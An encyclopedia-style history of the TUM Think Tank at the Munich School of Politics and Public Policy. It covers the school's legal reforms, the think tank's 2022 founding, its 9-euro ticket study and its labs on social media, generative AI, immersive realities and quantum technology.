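# The TUM Think Tank: its founding, structure and place within the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy

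## The school that houses the think tank, 1950 to 2021

The TUM Think Tank brings researchers together with people from government, business and civil society to work on technology and public policy, including artificial intelligence and online platforms. It dates from 2022 and is named after the Technical University of Munich (TUM), a public research university. Its host is the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy (Hochschule für Politik München, or HfP), a smaller institution attached to TUM. The HfP has its own law, which the Bavarian parliament, the Landtag, has rewritten several times since 2013. Those changes help explain the think tank's position.

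### Founding and early status

The Munich School of Politics and Public Policy says the Landtag founded it in July 1950 at the suggestion of the US occupying power. The founders modelled it on American political science and wanted civil servants' training to give them a better grasp of democracy and the rule of law.

When the Landtag debated the school's future on 4 June 2013, members recalled a wider audience. The Social Democrat Isabell Zacharias described a school for people who sat on district, town and city councils and needed reminding how democracy works (Bayerischer Landtag, *Protokollauszug 127. Plenum*, 2013). Michael Piazolo of the Free Voters, who had studied and taught there, read aloud from the founding document, which expressed the hope that all citizens would take a lively part in politics. The school accordingly admitted people without the Abitur, the school-leaving certificate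 normally required to enter a German university, and held classes from three in the afternoon so that students could keep their jobs.

The school's legal form in 1950 is less clear. The Bayerischer Landtag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform der Hochschule für Politik München* (2013), the reform bill debated that day, states that the school began on a private-law basis. Stadtarchiv München's *Hochschule für Politische Wissenschaften*, a file from 1951 to 1954 listed under an early form of the school's name, covers the school's establishment, a funding contribution and a members' meeting. Associations hold members' meetings, so the Landtag may well have backed a private association at first instead of creating a state body.

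The HfP got its own law on 27 October 1970, with support from all parties. The law made it an "institutionally independent institution" at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU), the city's other large university. According to the HfP, it has been a corporation under public law since February 1981, meaning a legal person created by the state that runs its own affairs within statutory limits.

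The school was neither a higher education institution under Bavaria's general university law nor a part of LMU, yet its students took a final LMU examination and received an academic degree for it. It had no full-time teaching staff of its own. Student fees covered some of its running costs, and the state grant covered over 98 per cent of the rest. Politicians liked to call the HfP "the Landtag's own university".

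### The quarrel with LMU and the reform of 2013

Around the end of 2011, LMU's senate resolved to end its cooperation with the school. Oliver Jörg, who chaired the Landtag's higher education committee for the governing Christian Social Union (CSU), told the chamber that he and his colleagues had found an ageing teaching staff, no accreditation, no move to the bachelor's and master's degrees that the rest of Europe was adopting, and serious differences between the two institutions. Theresa Schopper of the Greens thought the school had been closer to collapsing than to merely struggling. Zacharias said the Landtag could have closed it, since LMU's Geschwister-Scholl-Institut and other Bavarian institutions already taught political science. She and the others wanted to keep the school's practical focus, its closeness to parliament, and the chance to study alongside a job and without the Abitur.

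A subcommittee worked on a plan from April 2012 and reported in February 2013. The Landtag passed the reform, which all five parliamentary groups had sponsored, that June. The law gave the HfP an official English name, Bavarian School of Public Policy; Zacharias explained that the school belonged to Bavaria as a whole and not only to Munich. The law also provided for full-time professors and for bachelor's and master's programmes.

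Two of its provisions matter for the later think tank. The first is a list of tasks, to which the Landtag now added independent research and "application-oriented policy advice". The second clarifies the HfP's long-unclear status as an independent institution "at" a university. According to the Bayerischer Landtag bill, doubts about this status had disadvantaged the school's students, but the bill's sponsors did not want to merge the HfP into LMU. The HfP would therefore count as an institution of the university for its degree programmes and act independently in everything else. The same rule still applies, but the university is now TUM.

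### How the school came to TUM

The 2013 law left the HfP with LMU, which had just tried to get rid of it, and the arrangement lasted about a year and a half. The fullest account of the move to TUM comes from Wolfgang A. Herrmann, then president of TUM, who spoke at a ceremony in the Landtag on 13 October 2016. In *Die Neuausrichtung der Hochschule für Politik München*, Herrmann (2016) said that Markus Blume, a CSU member of the Landtag, gave him the idea of political science at TUM in a phone call at the end of April 2014. Blume had studied at the HfP and had sat since July 2013 on the reform board, through which the Landtag supervised the overhaul. *Bestellung der Mitglieder für den Reformbeirat der Hochschule für Politik München* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2013) lists him among the board's six parliamentary members.

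Herrmann put the idea to TUM's deans on 7 July 2014, at a retreat on the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain. He admitted he had been a little doubtful. One faculty after another came to support the idea, and those present immediately decided in favour, unanimously and without an agenda. They agreed on the next steps on the rack railway down.

This story was told at a celebration to the parliament that had made the gift, and the documents complicate it a little. The bill to replace LMU with TUM, the Bayerischer Landtag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Hochschule für Politik München* (2014), is dated 10 July 2014, three days after the retreat. Its sponsors, four parliamentary groups this time, referred to a plan that TUM had submitted at the reform board's request. Some of the drafting had almost certainly begun before the deans gave their approval. Herrmann also knew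 something of the matter before Blume telephoned him, since Jörg had thanked a "President Herrmann" in June 2013 among the many people who had helped with the reform. This is consistent with the telephone call, but it suggests that the retreat ratified a plan already well advanced.

The sponsors justified the change by TUM's strength in engineering and the natural sciences and did not blame LMU. They hoped that a school of politics alongside those fields would become a European "beacon" for practical political science and modern policy advice. The amended law, in force from 1 December 2014, gave the HfP a special focus on the interactions between politics, society, the economy and technology. Under the law, TUM's president would now propose the rector, and TUM would set up a faculty, the TUM School of Governance, to work alongside the HfP.

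As acting founding rector, Herrmann appointed an expert committee to advise on the profiles of five new professorships, according to TUM's *Expert committee advises on reform plan*. By his account, the five became seven. Two per cent of applicants succeeded, and one of the eight chosen candidates dropped out during negotiations. The new professors began work in March 2016, and in July the school moved into the Brienner Forum, a modern building on Königsplatz. Herrmann said in his speech that it took "exactly 18 months" to get from idea to first lectures, but by his own dates it took closer to 30.

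The school then changed its teaching to match the new focus, starting with a bachelor's programme in political science in the winter semester of 2016/17. Besides the usual branches of the discipline, students could take modules from engineering, the natural sciences and medicine on subjects such as energy, mobility and big data. They also spent several months on a practical project with a national or international institution. The master's programme in Politics and Technology followed a year later. In a programme document, TUM (2019) combined political science subjects such as "Democracy in the Digital Age" with modules from its technical faculties in fields such as digital technology, and saw this combination as a chance to be unique in Germany and abroad.

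### The law of 2021

By then TUM was merging its faculties into larger units called schools, under a plan that the federal and state governments supported through their Excellence Strategy for universities. The HfP's reform period was due to end in September 2020, and the Bayerischer Landtag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Hochschule für Politik München* (2020) proposed extending it by a year to coordinate the reform with TUM's reorganisation. On 1 October 2021 the TUM School of Governance was to merge into a new TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology. The HfP's law named the School of Governance, so the Landtag had to amend it again.

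Members of five parties, with Blume listed first, introduced the *Gesetzentwurf zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Hochschule für Politik München* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2021) on 14 July 2021. The Landtag held the final vote without debate on 11 November, according to its *Protokollauszug 96. Plenum* (2021). The resulting law, the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Hochschule für Politik München* (Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt, 2021), is dated 23 November and took effect on 1 December.

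Much of it is administrative. The English name became Munich School of Politics and Public Policy, which the sponsors thought described the school's field better. The new TUM school replaced the old faculty. The HfP now had enough professors for them to elect six of their number to its senate, where each had previously held a seat automatically. The professors whom TUM had been sending to the senate left it, because the sponsors judged the two institutions well enough connected already. TUM's president gained a seat on the HfP's advisory council, which adopts its budget, in place of two other TUM representatives.

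The HfP had been tasked with policy advice since 2013. In a one-line change relevant to the think tank, the Landtag added the preparation of "opinions and recommendations" on political, economic, ecological and social challenges. In the summer of 2021, the year before the TUM Think Tank opened, the sponsors, who came from five parties, explained in their reasons that they had in mind a think tank at the HfP that would work with TUM's research institutions. The term "think tank" appears only in those reasons. The law does not say what sort of unit should carry out the task, so it neither requires the school to have a think tank nor protects the existing one.

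### Two institutions side by side

The HfP and the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology are easy to confuse because they work in the same fields and share people. The School is the part of TUM that brings together the university's own social sciences, while the HfP is a separate legal person. Under the current text of the Freistaat Bayern's *Gesetz über die Hochschule für Politik München* (1970), the Bavarian science ministry supervises the HfP, and the state's general university law applies to the HfP only where a provision expressly says so. The same act calls the School the HfP's "corresponding institution", through which TUM supports it.

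A professor at the HfP holds a TUM post and has TUM's president as their superior, but owes TUM only two hours of teaching a week and does the rest at the HfP. Research assistants on the HfP's own academic staff have contracts with the HfP. Students enrol in HfP programmes and graduate with TUM degrees.

The HfP counts as an institution of TUM only when it runs degree programmes. Policy advice is a separate task, which the HfP carries out independently under the 2013 formula. By the wording of the law, then, the TUM Think Tank's advisory work legally belongs to the HfP and not, despite the unit's name, to TUM.

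### One person in both offices

Since 2014, Bavarian law has allowed the HfP's rector to serve also as dean of the TUM faculty beside it. The rule's sponsors cited the HfP's double status as a corporation and a university institution. Today the advisory council may permit this with the agreement of TUM's president. In its explanatory section, the Bayerischer Landtag bill of 2021 added that TUM's president, when proposing a rector, should ensure that the candidate also covers the range of the new School, so that the two institutions develop together.

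Urs Gasser, a Swiss legal scholar, became both founding dean of the new School and rector of the HfP, as well as TUM's professor of public policy, governance and innovative technology. He had been a professor at the University of St. Gallen, where he also directed a research centre for information law. From 2009 to 2021, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*, he was executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and its effects, and from 2013 he was also Professor of Practice at Harvard Law School. His research concerns the social and regulatory consequences of new technologies, including artificial intelligence and quantum technology.

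In *What does society need from us?*, an interview TUM published on 9 February 2022, Gasser explained the move. After almost twenty years in the United States, he had been thinking about where to spend the second half of his career, and he liked TUM's view of how the role of a university was changing. His first aim for the School was to work out what a social science institution can contribute at a technical university. He wanted engineers to accept that their technologies succeed only if they also fit their social, political, economic and ethical setting, an approach TUM calls human-centered engineering.

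Gasser's other theme was the poor fit between research and politics, which the Covid-19 pandemic had exposed. He said that politicians have to decide faster than scientists work, and that scientists love complexity, while politicians must simplify to explain their decisions to the public. "Good teaching alone is not enough. Excellent research alone is not enough," he said. A university also had to explain its ideas in a way that outsiders could understand. He did not mention a think tank in the interview, although the law giving the HfP the task of writing recommendations had been in force for ten weeks.

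## The founding in 2022 and the people in charge

The TUM Think Tank first had a lab, then a managing director and finally rooms. Gasser became rector of the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy (HfP) on 1 October 2021, the handover date given in *Successful completion of the reform phase of the Hochschule für Politik München*, a notice on the website of the outgoing rector, Eugénia da Conceição-Heldt. On 25 March 2022 the school launched the Re-Boot Social Media Lab, a project on improving social media, and eleven teams from fields including computer science and sports science presented their ideas. The school announced the lab as the new initiative "at the TUM Think Tank". The announcement mentions a press interview of 8 April, so the school wrote it at least two weeks after the launch, and the think tank's name may be slightly newer than the lab.

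Markus Siewert, a political scientist already working at the school, became managing director in April, according to his BST Europe profile page, *Markus Siewert*. The team moved into its rooms at the HfP in mid-June. The think tank was already funding research by then. In *A nation-wide experiment*, a project report of 1 June, Loder, Cantner and colleagues (2022) thanked it for "financial and organizational support" and described it as led by Gasser.

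It is less clear who decided to found the think tank. The *Tätigkeitsbericht 2022*, the activity report of the Hochschule für Politik München (HfP) for that year, and the think tank chapter in the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023* both give the year and place of the founding but name no person or body behind it. No founding resolution by the HfP's senate or advisory council appears to be public. The HfP has put its activity reports online since 2021, but Gasser introduced the 2022 chapter as the first detailed account of the think tank, so any earlier mention was probably brief. The school may not have needed a formal act, because the law of 2021 already called for recommendations from it and left the form open.

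Biographies credit Gasser with the think tank, and the one from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, says he "spearheaded" it. Speakers often supply such biographies themselves, but this one agrees with the acknowledgement of June 2022 and with the timing, six months into his term as rector.

### Purpose and the two pillars

In its 2022 report, the HfP justified the new unit by pointing to "wicked problems", which it defined as challenges that combine extreme complexity, fundamental uncertainty and several layers of difficulty. Its examples were climate protection, the energy crisis, the shift to a circular economy and the human-centred design of new technologies. Its reasoning was that no single actor can solve such problems, so researchers, companies, officials and citizens need a place to work on them together through dialogue, learning and experiment. The think tank would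 provide that place. The definition is loose, since most of the problems ministers deal with are complex and uncertain, and it gives little indication of what the think tank would turn down.

The "double question" that the think tank asks of its work is narrower. Its partner Agora Verkehrswende, a transport policy think tank, sets out the question in an online profile, *TUM Think Tank*. The first half is how people can design technologies in a democratic, responsible and human-centred way. The second is how people can use technologies for the good of society. The first half is mainly for engineers, whom Gasser had wanted to win over since he arrived. The second also concerns governments, companies and anyone else who decides where to use a finished technology.

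To pursue these aims, the think tank began building two "pillars" in 2022. One consists of applied project initiatives, most of which it calls labs. Each studies one subject in depth, tries to develop solutions and supplies evidence for policy advice. The school hoped the initiatives would also bring research findings to the public and politicians faster. Gasser called this idea a "Think and Do Tank".

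The other pillar is networks, which the think tank builds through workshops, public events and lecture series. Among its first events, in the winter semester of 2022/23, eight on the governance of technology drew about 200 guests in total, and three short sessions on public engagement and science communication drew about 50. A three-part online series on the 9-euro ticket, which the think tank organised with Agora Verkehrswende and the foundation Stiftung Mercator, had more than 1,000 participants. The online format probably helped attendance, as did the subject, which was being debated nationwide.

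### Gasser and Siewert

Gasser heads and legally represents the school to which the think tank belongs. Siewert runs the think tank day to day. The school calls him *Geschäftsführer* in German and managing director in English. Some texts use "executive director", but this is not the organisation's own term.

Siewert studied political science and contemporary history in Freiburg and took his doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt in 2017, with a dissertation on how US presidents engage in the legislative process and how often they succeed. After posts in Frankfurt, Berlin and Freiburg, he worked from 2019 to 2022 as a senior researcher and lecturer at the HfP's professorship for policy analysis, according to the school. There he studied how governments and parties respond to digitalisation and artificial intelligence. In one paper from that time, he, Pascal König and Stefan Wurster, the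 professor he worked for, found that consumers would pay extra for AI that can explain its decisions but not for "green" AI. He also co-edited a German handbook of methods in political science.

1E9's *Markus Siewert*, a speaker page for a 2024 technology festival, describes him as shaping a fast-growing set of labs with his team and building a network of partners from universities, industry, the public sector and civil society. He also presents the think tank to outsiders and to TUM itself. In May 2025 he gave a talk at TUM's Institute for Advanced Study. The announcement, TUM-IAS's *From Ideas to Impact* (2025), described the think tank as a space for dialogue and experimentation, much as the school had in 2022.

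Both men still held their posts in the summer of 2026. Hochschule für Politik München's *Legal Notice* listed Gasser as rector in July, and the BST Europe profile listed Siewert as managing director in August.

### Mobilität.Leben, the first large project

The think tank's first large project, Mobilität.Leben ("Mobility.Life"), was a study of a cheap train and bus ticket. It relied on a smartphone app to measure how people used the ticket, but it had little to do with the design of technology.

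The ticket was part of the German government's response to the jump in prices that followed Russia's attack on Ukraine. From June to August 2022, passengers could use all local and regional public transport in the country, but not long-distance trains, for 9 euros a month. Existing passes cost more than ten times as much, and the single fare replaced those of some sixty transport districts. The government also cut fuel taxes for the same three months, but Loder, Cantner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Germany's nationwide travel experiment in 2022* that drivers hardly felt the cut because market prices moved so much.

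Researchers call an event like this a natural experiment because they can almost never change a whole country's fares themselves. To use it, the team had to measure how people travelled before the ticket started, and they had hardly any time. *The Mobilität.Leben Study* (Loder, Dahmen and colleagues, 2024), the project's methods paper, gives the dates. The government announced the ticket on 24 March, the day before the think tank's first lab opened, and parliament passed it on 20 May. The team announced the study on 23 May and recorded the first journeys on 25 May, a week before the ticket started on 1 June. Android users could install the app only from 30 May, which left two days to record their ordinary travel.

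Klaus Bogenberger and Allister Loder, traffic researchers at TUM, led a group that also included economists, automotive engineers and political scientists. Siewert co-wrote the first report. According to TUM's press release from that summer, *Digital data on mobility patterns in the Munich region*, the think tank coordinated the study in cooperation with MCube, a Munich research cluster on urban mobility.

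The group combined several kinds of data:

- Three questionnaires, before, during and after the ticket's three months, covered travel, household finances and political attitudes. The third also asked people to choose between imaginary successor tickets at different prices.
- The app logged a phone's position and sent it to a server, where an outside company's machine-learning software inferred whether the owner was walking, driving or on a train. Participants could correct the result.
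- About 6,000 detectors under Munich's streets counted cars, as a check on what individuals reported.

The school's account also mentions interviews.

The researchers recruited 1,342 people, mostly from the Munich region, through a media campaign and offered them a 30-euro voucher for completing the surveys and using the app until September. Because people who answer a newspaper appeal about public transport are unlikely to be typical, the researchers also paid an agency to recruit a more representative group of 919 people from all over Germany, who filled in questionnaires but did not use the app. Of the 2,261 initial participants, 637 provided the most complete data, from the app and all three questionnaires.

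The HfP reported over 1,000 participants in its 2022 report and more than 3,000 in the next, by which time the study also covered the ticket's successor, the Deutschlandticket. Loder and colleagues counted 2,624 over the full twenty months, of whom 1,140 used the app. They left out an undisclosed number of people who had asked them to delete their data. This may explain part of the difference, but it would take almost 400 such requests to explain all of it. Only 218 people completed the surveys and recorded their travel from before the first ticket until well after the start of the second.

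### What the study found, and how fast

By the end of 2022, the group had published five reports and a policy brief. The first report came out on 1 June and described the study's design. Cantner and colleagues (2022) followed with results from the first questionnaire on 21 June. The third report, *A nation-wide experiment* (2022), appeared on 31 August, the ticket's last day, and the fourth, by Loder and colleagues (2022), came out on 19 October. The school counted about 30 interviews and background pieces in newspapers, on radio and on television by the end of the year. It later named *Der Spiegel*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the broadcaster ZDF among the outlets.

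By mid-July, according to TUM, 35 per cent of participants were using public transport more often, and 22 per cent were new users. Only 3 per cent were using their own cars less. "Many people made public transportation part of their everyday lives," Bogenberger said.

In a 2024 review of their own and others' work, Loder and colleagues wrote that every study had found a large rise in public transport use during the three months and a return almost to the old level afterwards. In their 2023 paper, they estimated the shift from car to public transport at around 5 per cent by distance and 7 per cent by number of trips while the ticket was valid. They concluded that governments need other measures besides cheap fares to make travel sustainable.

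Outside research reached similar conclusions. The ifo institute, an economic research body in Munich, found that car traffic fell by around 5 per cent while train delays rose sharply, as reported in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's 9-euro public transport ticket used more for leisure*. Liebensteiner, Losert and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Germany's 9-Euro Ticket* that the ticket succeeded in filling trains and buses but not in getting people out of their cars. The transport companies' association, which surveyed more than 200,000 people, estimated that a tenth of public transport trips that summer had replaced car trips. These figures measure different things, so their closeness proves little, but none of them suggests that Mobilität.Leben's main result is wrong.

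The study's price figures are a better example of how quick results can mislead. In September 2022, while politicians were discussing a successor ticket, the team reported that participants in the Munich region would pay an average of 52.39 euros a month, against 47.74 euros in the national sample, according to the German science press release service idw. The Deutschlandticket arrived in May 2023 at 49 euros, close to both averages. But *Die Studie Mobilität.Leben*, Loder's slides for an Agora Verkehrswende webinar, gave figures from the end of September under which only a quarter of people would buy a ticket at 49 euros. Half would buy one at 29 euros, and a quarter wanted no ticket or would pay nothing. An official who had seen only the first average would have expected many more customers. An average can hide such a spread, and enthusiasm may also have cooled after the summer of cheap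 tickets ended.

The team had more time before the Deutschlandticket started, and it recruited participants again. Among participants who held the new ticket, public transport's share of daily travel rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, according to idw. People who had already owned a season ticket cut their car use by only 7 per cent. TUM's *Results of Munich mobility study on Germany's 49 Euro Ticket* notes that the app data came from 506 ticket holders. The researchers wanted to assess more fully what the subsidy cost taxpayers and what it saved.

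The project was fast enough to meet Gasser's hope that research could keep pace with politics. The unit, which had no rooms of its own, helped start the study within days of a vote in parliament, and the researchers released results while the ticket was still on sale. They admit in the methods paper that, because of this speed, the baseline was short and they could not properly test the design beforehand.

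The team gave its reports and policy brief to the City of Munich, the transport operators and the relevant Bavarian ministries. The city, the operators and the state's transport ministry also had representatives on a commission that supported the project, so the findings reached people who had reason to read them. It is hard to tell whether anyone used the results, because the HfP's account of 2022 ends with the handover and doesn't mention any decision that the recipients changed in response.

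## How the labs, task force and working groups operate, 2022 to 2026

The think tank's later projects followed the model of Mobilität.Leben, in which Siewert's team coordinated the work and people from elsewhere in the HfP and TUM did the research. Professors who join a lab keep their chairs, their teaching and their own staff. The think tank contributes rooms, events, publicity, contacts outside the university and sometimes money. It therefore needs few employees and can take up a new subject as soon as a few professors want to work on it.

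The drawback is that credit is hard to divide. If a professor's group develops software in a lab, both the chair and the think tank can list it among their results, and an outsider can't tell whether the group would have built it anyway.

For 2023, the Hochschule für Politik München reported that the think tank had worked with 85 researchers, from doctoral students to professors, in fields including engineering and medicine. It co-organised more than 60 public events and internal workshops for its labs and programmes, and hosted 70 events as a venue for partners inside and outside the university. These are the school's own figures, which do not measure the effect of the work and are hard to check. At the end of its chapter on the think tank, the school thanks the labs' researchers by name, but lists only 60 different people, a few of them students or outsiders. The researchers not named may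 have been assistants in the professors' teams.

### The Reboot Social Media Lab

At the launch in March 2022, the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy opened its first lab to all TUM researchers and affiliated partners. Anyone interested could write to Siewert. By the end of the year, according to the school, six interdisciplinary research groups formed the core of the lab, which the think tank financed. The school does not explain how the eleven teams from the launch became six groups, and it names no head of the lab. The professors seem to have run their groups separately.

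The groups aimed to help particular sections of the population handle social media, make public debate there healthier, and put the platforms to better use for the common good. The school described four of the resulting projects in its report for 2023.

Anna Keune, who researches learning technologies, and her team held nine workshops for more than 170 people aged 11 to 18 to learn how young users deal with the algorithms that select what they see. Together they charted the participants' routines for building, sharing and curating their feeds, and the researchers then began to design lessons based on them.

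InstaClone is a teaching tool that looks and works like Instagram, but its operators control it completely, and built-in dashboards show pupils how a platform collects and processes data. Doris Holzberger, Tilman Michaeli and Jürgen Pfeffer, professors of educational psychology, computer science teaching and computational social science, developed it with their teams. They tested it with teachers and added lesson materials on data protection, algorithms, fake news and hate speech. The first prototype became a usable product within a year. The HfP does not report how many schools use it or what pupils learn from it.

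REMODE is a method for assessing the risks of social media with the help of users. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to examine what harm their services may cause, and the HfP expects them to involve users more. A team under Christian Djeffal, TUM's professor of law, science and technology, therefore developed a procedure and a set of tools for involving the people most affected by hate speech, manipulation or beauty filters. The team revised the method over several workshops with platform staff, regulators, civil society groups, researchers and users. This early contact may make platforms more likely to adopt REMODE, but the HfP names no company that has used it for its own assessment.

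The fourth project has the clearest record of use. Elke Langbein and Daniela Schwarz, who work on sports and health teaching, developed prototypes with students and Special Olympics athletes to make social media easier for people with intellectual disabilities. They used what they learned to train and support athletes at the Special Olympics winter games in Bad Tölz and the World Games in Berlin.

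Besides research, the lab was meant to build a community of practice, a standing network of people from different institutions who work on the same practical problem. It began with a series of public lectures and workshops. Till Behnke, head of the neighbourhood network nebenan.de, presented his site as an alternative to the global platforms, and Charles Bahr, a former TikTok manager, described a platform he wanted to build for Generation Z.

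In 2023 the network shifted its focus to online hate and false information. Its members came from TikTok, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia, and from the Bavarian justice ministry, the public prosecutor's office, the police and the state media regulator. They also included victims' and civil rights organisations such as HateAid and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte. The members met at workshops in February and November.

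The lab and the justice ministry held three more events that year on putting the Digital Services Act into practice. At one, Justice Minister Georg Eisenreich and Gasser discussed the law's strengths and weaknesses with Google, HateAid and the prosecutors. The other two were working sessions between the justice authorities and the platforms, joined by civil society groups, start-ups and researchers. The HfP lists the subjects and guests but doesn't mention any agreement or change of procedure resulting from the meetings.

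### The Generative AI Task Force

The think tank set up its task force to advise people who had to make decisions in less time than the year a lab can take to build something. Becker (2023) announced the group for TUM's press office in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that governments, regulators and companies were struggling to make informed decisions about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or computer code. He also noted that experts had just called for a pause of at least six months in developing the most powerful of these systems.

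Gasser chairs the task force with Enkelejda Kasneci, a TUM professor who studies technologies for learning. It had 18 founding members, all professors, in subjects including machine learning, law, medical ethics, radiation oncology, design and philosophy. The announcement does not describe a way to apply. By the end of the year, the HfP reported 23 members but listed only 21 names.

The task force planned three kinds of work, and Gasser put "the rapid development of guidelines and regulatory approaches" first. It also wanted to offer a forum where officials, companies, civil society groups and students could bring practical problems to its experts. The third aim was to identify coming developments early and involve citizens in judging them.

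In 2023, the task force made the most progress on the second of these plans. In September and December, it trained more than 100 officials from federal, state and local government to assess AI for use in public administration. It ran the training with the GovTech Campus Deutschland, which works on technology for government, and the Responsible Technology Hub, a student group. The task force also worked with the Thai government's Electronic Transactions Development Agency to hold an "AI Governance Clinic" on putting AI guidelines into practice.

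Members also testified as experts before federal and state parliamentary committees and contributed to the update of the German government's AI strategy through an OECD review. Abroad, the group worked with the German Foreign Office, the development agency GIZ and governments in Latin America and Asia. The talks covered topics such as how to set up a regulator or a "sandbox" in which developers can test AI under supervision.

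It is hard to say how much of this the task force made possible. The HfP does not name the committees or the task force members who spoke to them, and parliaments might well have invited the same professors anyway. The school's report also lists no guidelines published under the task force's name, although Gasser had put these first.

Public involvement was fairly light. At a festival in the Deutsches Museum and another in Munich's museum quarter, visitors tried ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney and talked with researchers about how such tools might affect work and democracy.

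Gasser's old contacts helped the think tank work internationally. In May 2023, it co-organised a conference on generative AI at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Over 100 people from five continents took part. That year the think tank also joined the Network of Centers for Internet and Society, a group of some 50 to 60 research centres and think tanks around the world.

### The Immersive Realities Working Group

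Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers started the Immersive Realities Working Group at the end of 2022 to study virtual reality, augmented reality and related technologies, and their effects on politics, business and everyday life. Sofie Schönborn, from Gasser's chair, heads the group, which admits new members twice a year through an open call. At the end of 2023 it had 14 members from the HfP and TUM, two of whom the school lists simply as students. Another four came from outside, including a professor in Norway and a representative of the industry network XR Hub Bavaria.

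The group meets monthly with invited guests, according to TUM's *Immersive Realities Reading Group*. Members write blog posts and workshop reports and present their research to one another. In November 2023 they held a workshop at the Konrad Adenauer Foundation on the global governance of the metaverse, the idea of a shared virtual world. The programme of the Internet Governance Forum (2023), a yearly United Nations meeting, includes a "launch session" for the group, which was by then about a year old. It also lists partners at BI Norwegian Business School and the University of Zurich.

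In the autumn of 2023 the think tank ran a members-only project competition. Entries had to lead to an applied concept or a basic working product, and outside experts helped judge them. The winning team proposed a virtual environment in which users talk to AI characters that explain how such conversational systems work. The project was due to start in January 2024 and was to include the team's own evaluation of whether the method teaches people anything. The HfP reports no such evaluation for InstaClone.

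The group has since opened some of its work to non-members. From 13 to 15 November 2025, it organised a hackathon at the think tank on combining AI with virtual and augmented reality. TUM's institute for ethics in artificial intelligence, the IEAI, co-organised for the second time. Bachelor's, master's and doctoral students from universities in France, Germany and Ireland could enter, in Munich or online (IEAI, *Immersive Realities Hackathon 2025*, 2025). They formed teams, built prototypes with mentors' help and competed for awards in technical excellence, innovation and ethics. The IEAI also runs its own research project within the working group, the *Immersive Realities Ethics Project* (2026).

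### The Quantum Social Lab

TUM calls the Quantum Social Lab a joint initiative of the think tank and Gasser's professorship, and Gasser leads it with Fabienne Marco and Philip Pfaller. The lab studies how second-generation quantum technologies, such as quantum computers, more precise sensors and a quantum internet, affect society. A future quantum computer might, for example, break the encryption that protects data today.

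The lab began with the Transatlantic Quantum Forum, a two-day workshop that four American and European research centres organised in September 2022. The HfP gave it four tasks: to research how to govern these technologies, build a network of people from industry, politics and civil society, produce teaching materials, and form a group of students and young professionals called the Young Quantum Social Scientists. In its next report, the school described the think tank as "incubating" the lab, a start-up term for supporting a new venture until it can operate independently.

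Research comes first in that plan, but the HfP's account of 2023 is mostly about teaching and art. The largest project, QuantWorld, is an online learning platform that introduces people to quantum technologies through medicine, banking and mobility, subjects they know from daily life or work. Its partners are the Fraunhofer institute AISEC, which works on computer security, and TUM's university hospital. The first seven Young Quantum Social Scientists joined in December 2023 on a one-year scholarship. They help test the learning modules and do their own research.

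Students in a seminar on art and quantum technology had already produced two works for international festivals. For "Proton 3: A Song of Quantum", they turned signals from quantum experiments and the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, into sound. The "Quantum Cipher Garden" used black light to illustrate information security in the age of quantum cryptography. Both works probably reached people who don't read policy papers, though neither is policy advice in the usual sense.

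### The Public Policy Impact Program

Student groups can apply to the Public Policy Impact Program, which gives them a base at the think tank and helps them find contacts and develop projects that involve politics, business or the wider public. The program's first round, from January to September 2023, supported two groups, the Responsible Technology Hub and 100 Voices One Planet.

The Responsible Technology Hub, a student group, had already held workshops and a film night at the think tank in 2022, and in 2023 it was helping the professors on the task force to train officials. The HfP planned a larger second round for 2024, in which SailSetters, Model United Nations TUM and PushQuantum would join the two returning groups.

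### Additions since 2023 and the position in 2026

The HfP announced several new labs and programmes for 2024 but, as far as public notices show, has not formally closed any of the old ones. The best guide to which still exist is therefore how recently each was active.

| Unit | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|
| Reboot Social Media Lab | A two-day workshop on toxic speech online, its main subject, which the Hochschule für Politik München announced in 2024 |
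| Generative AI Task Force | A meeting with Bavaria's science minister in February 2024; undated work with the state's auditors |
| Immersive Realities Working Group | Listed by TUM as "ongoing" in August 2026 |
| Quantum Social Lab | Listed by TUM as "ongoing" in August 2026 |
| Public Policy Impact Program | Second round, planned for 2024 |
| Urban Digitainability Lab | New in the HfP's report for 2024 |

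The task force is the hardest group to trace. It planned a "roadshow" for 2024 with byte, Bavaria's digital agency, to try out uses of generative AI with staff of the state ministries. On 6 February 2024, the think tank's leaders discussed the task force with Markus Blume, the science minister, who had earlier suggested bringing political science to TUM (TUM, 2024). An undated notice, *Bavaria's administrations on the path to digital transformation*, reports that the think tank, the task force and the digital agency took AI tools to the Bavarian Supreme Audit Office. The partners and purpose match the roadshow, so the notice probably dates from 2024 or later. There is no similar evidence of work in 2026, and the group may have stopped meeting without an announcement.

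The working group may be changing its name. TUM now titles the group's page "Immersive Realities Reading Group" but still calls it a "working group" in the text, as the IEAI did when it advertised the hackathon.

The Urban Digitainability Lab, whose name joins "digital" and "sustainability", is the clearest addition. Stefan Wurster, the professor for whom Siewert used to work, leads the research, according to the Hochschule für Politik München. The lab helps cities become both greener and more digital. It concentrates on health, mobility and living, and invites city officials, researchers, companies and civil society groups to take part, according to the TUM Think Tank's *Urban Digitainability Lab*. Its staffing is also unusual. In *Community Expert + Transformation Trainer + Research Assistant*, the think tank and Wurster's chair advertised three full-time, fixed-term posts to build up the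 lab, which professors could hardly have done alongside their other duties.

The START Public Maker Lab is less clearly part of the think tank. Its students work with cities, municipalities and ministries on cutting bureaucracy, and the Hochschule für Politik München advertised its launch. But the invitation, *LAUNCH NIGHT!*, lists the think tank only as the location. The think tank lends its rooms to many groups, so it may have only hosted the launch.

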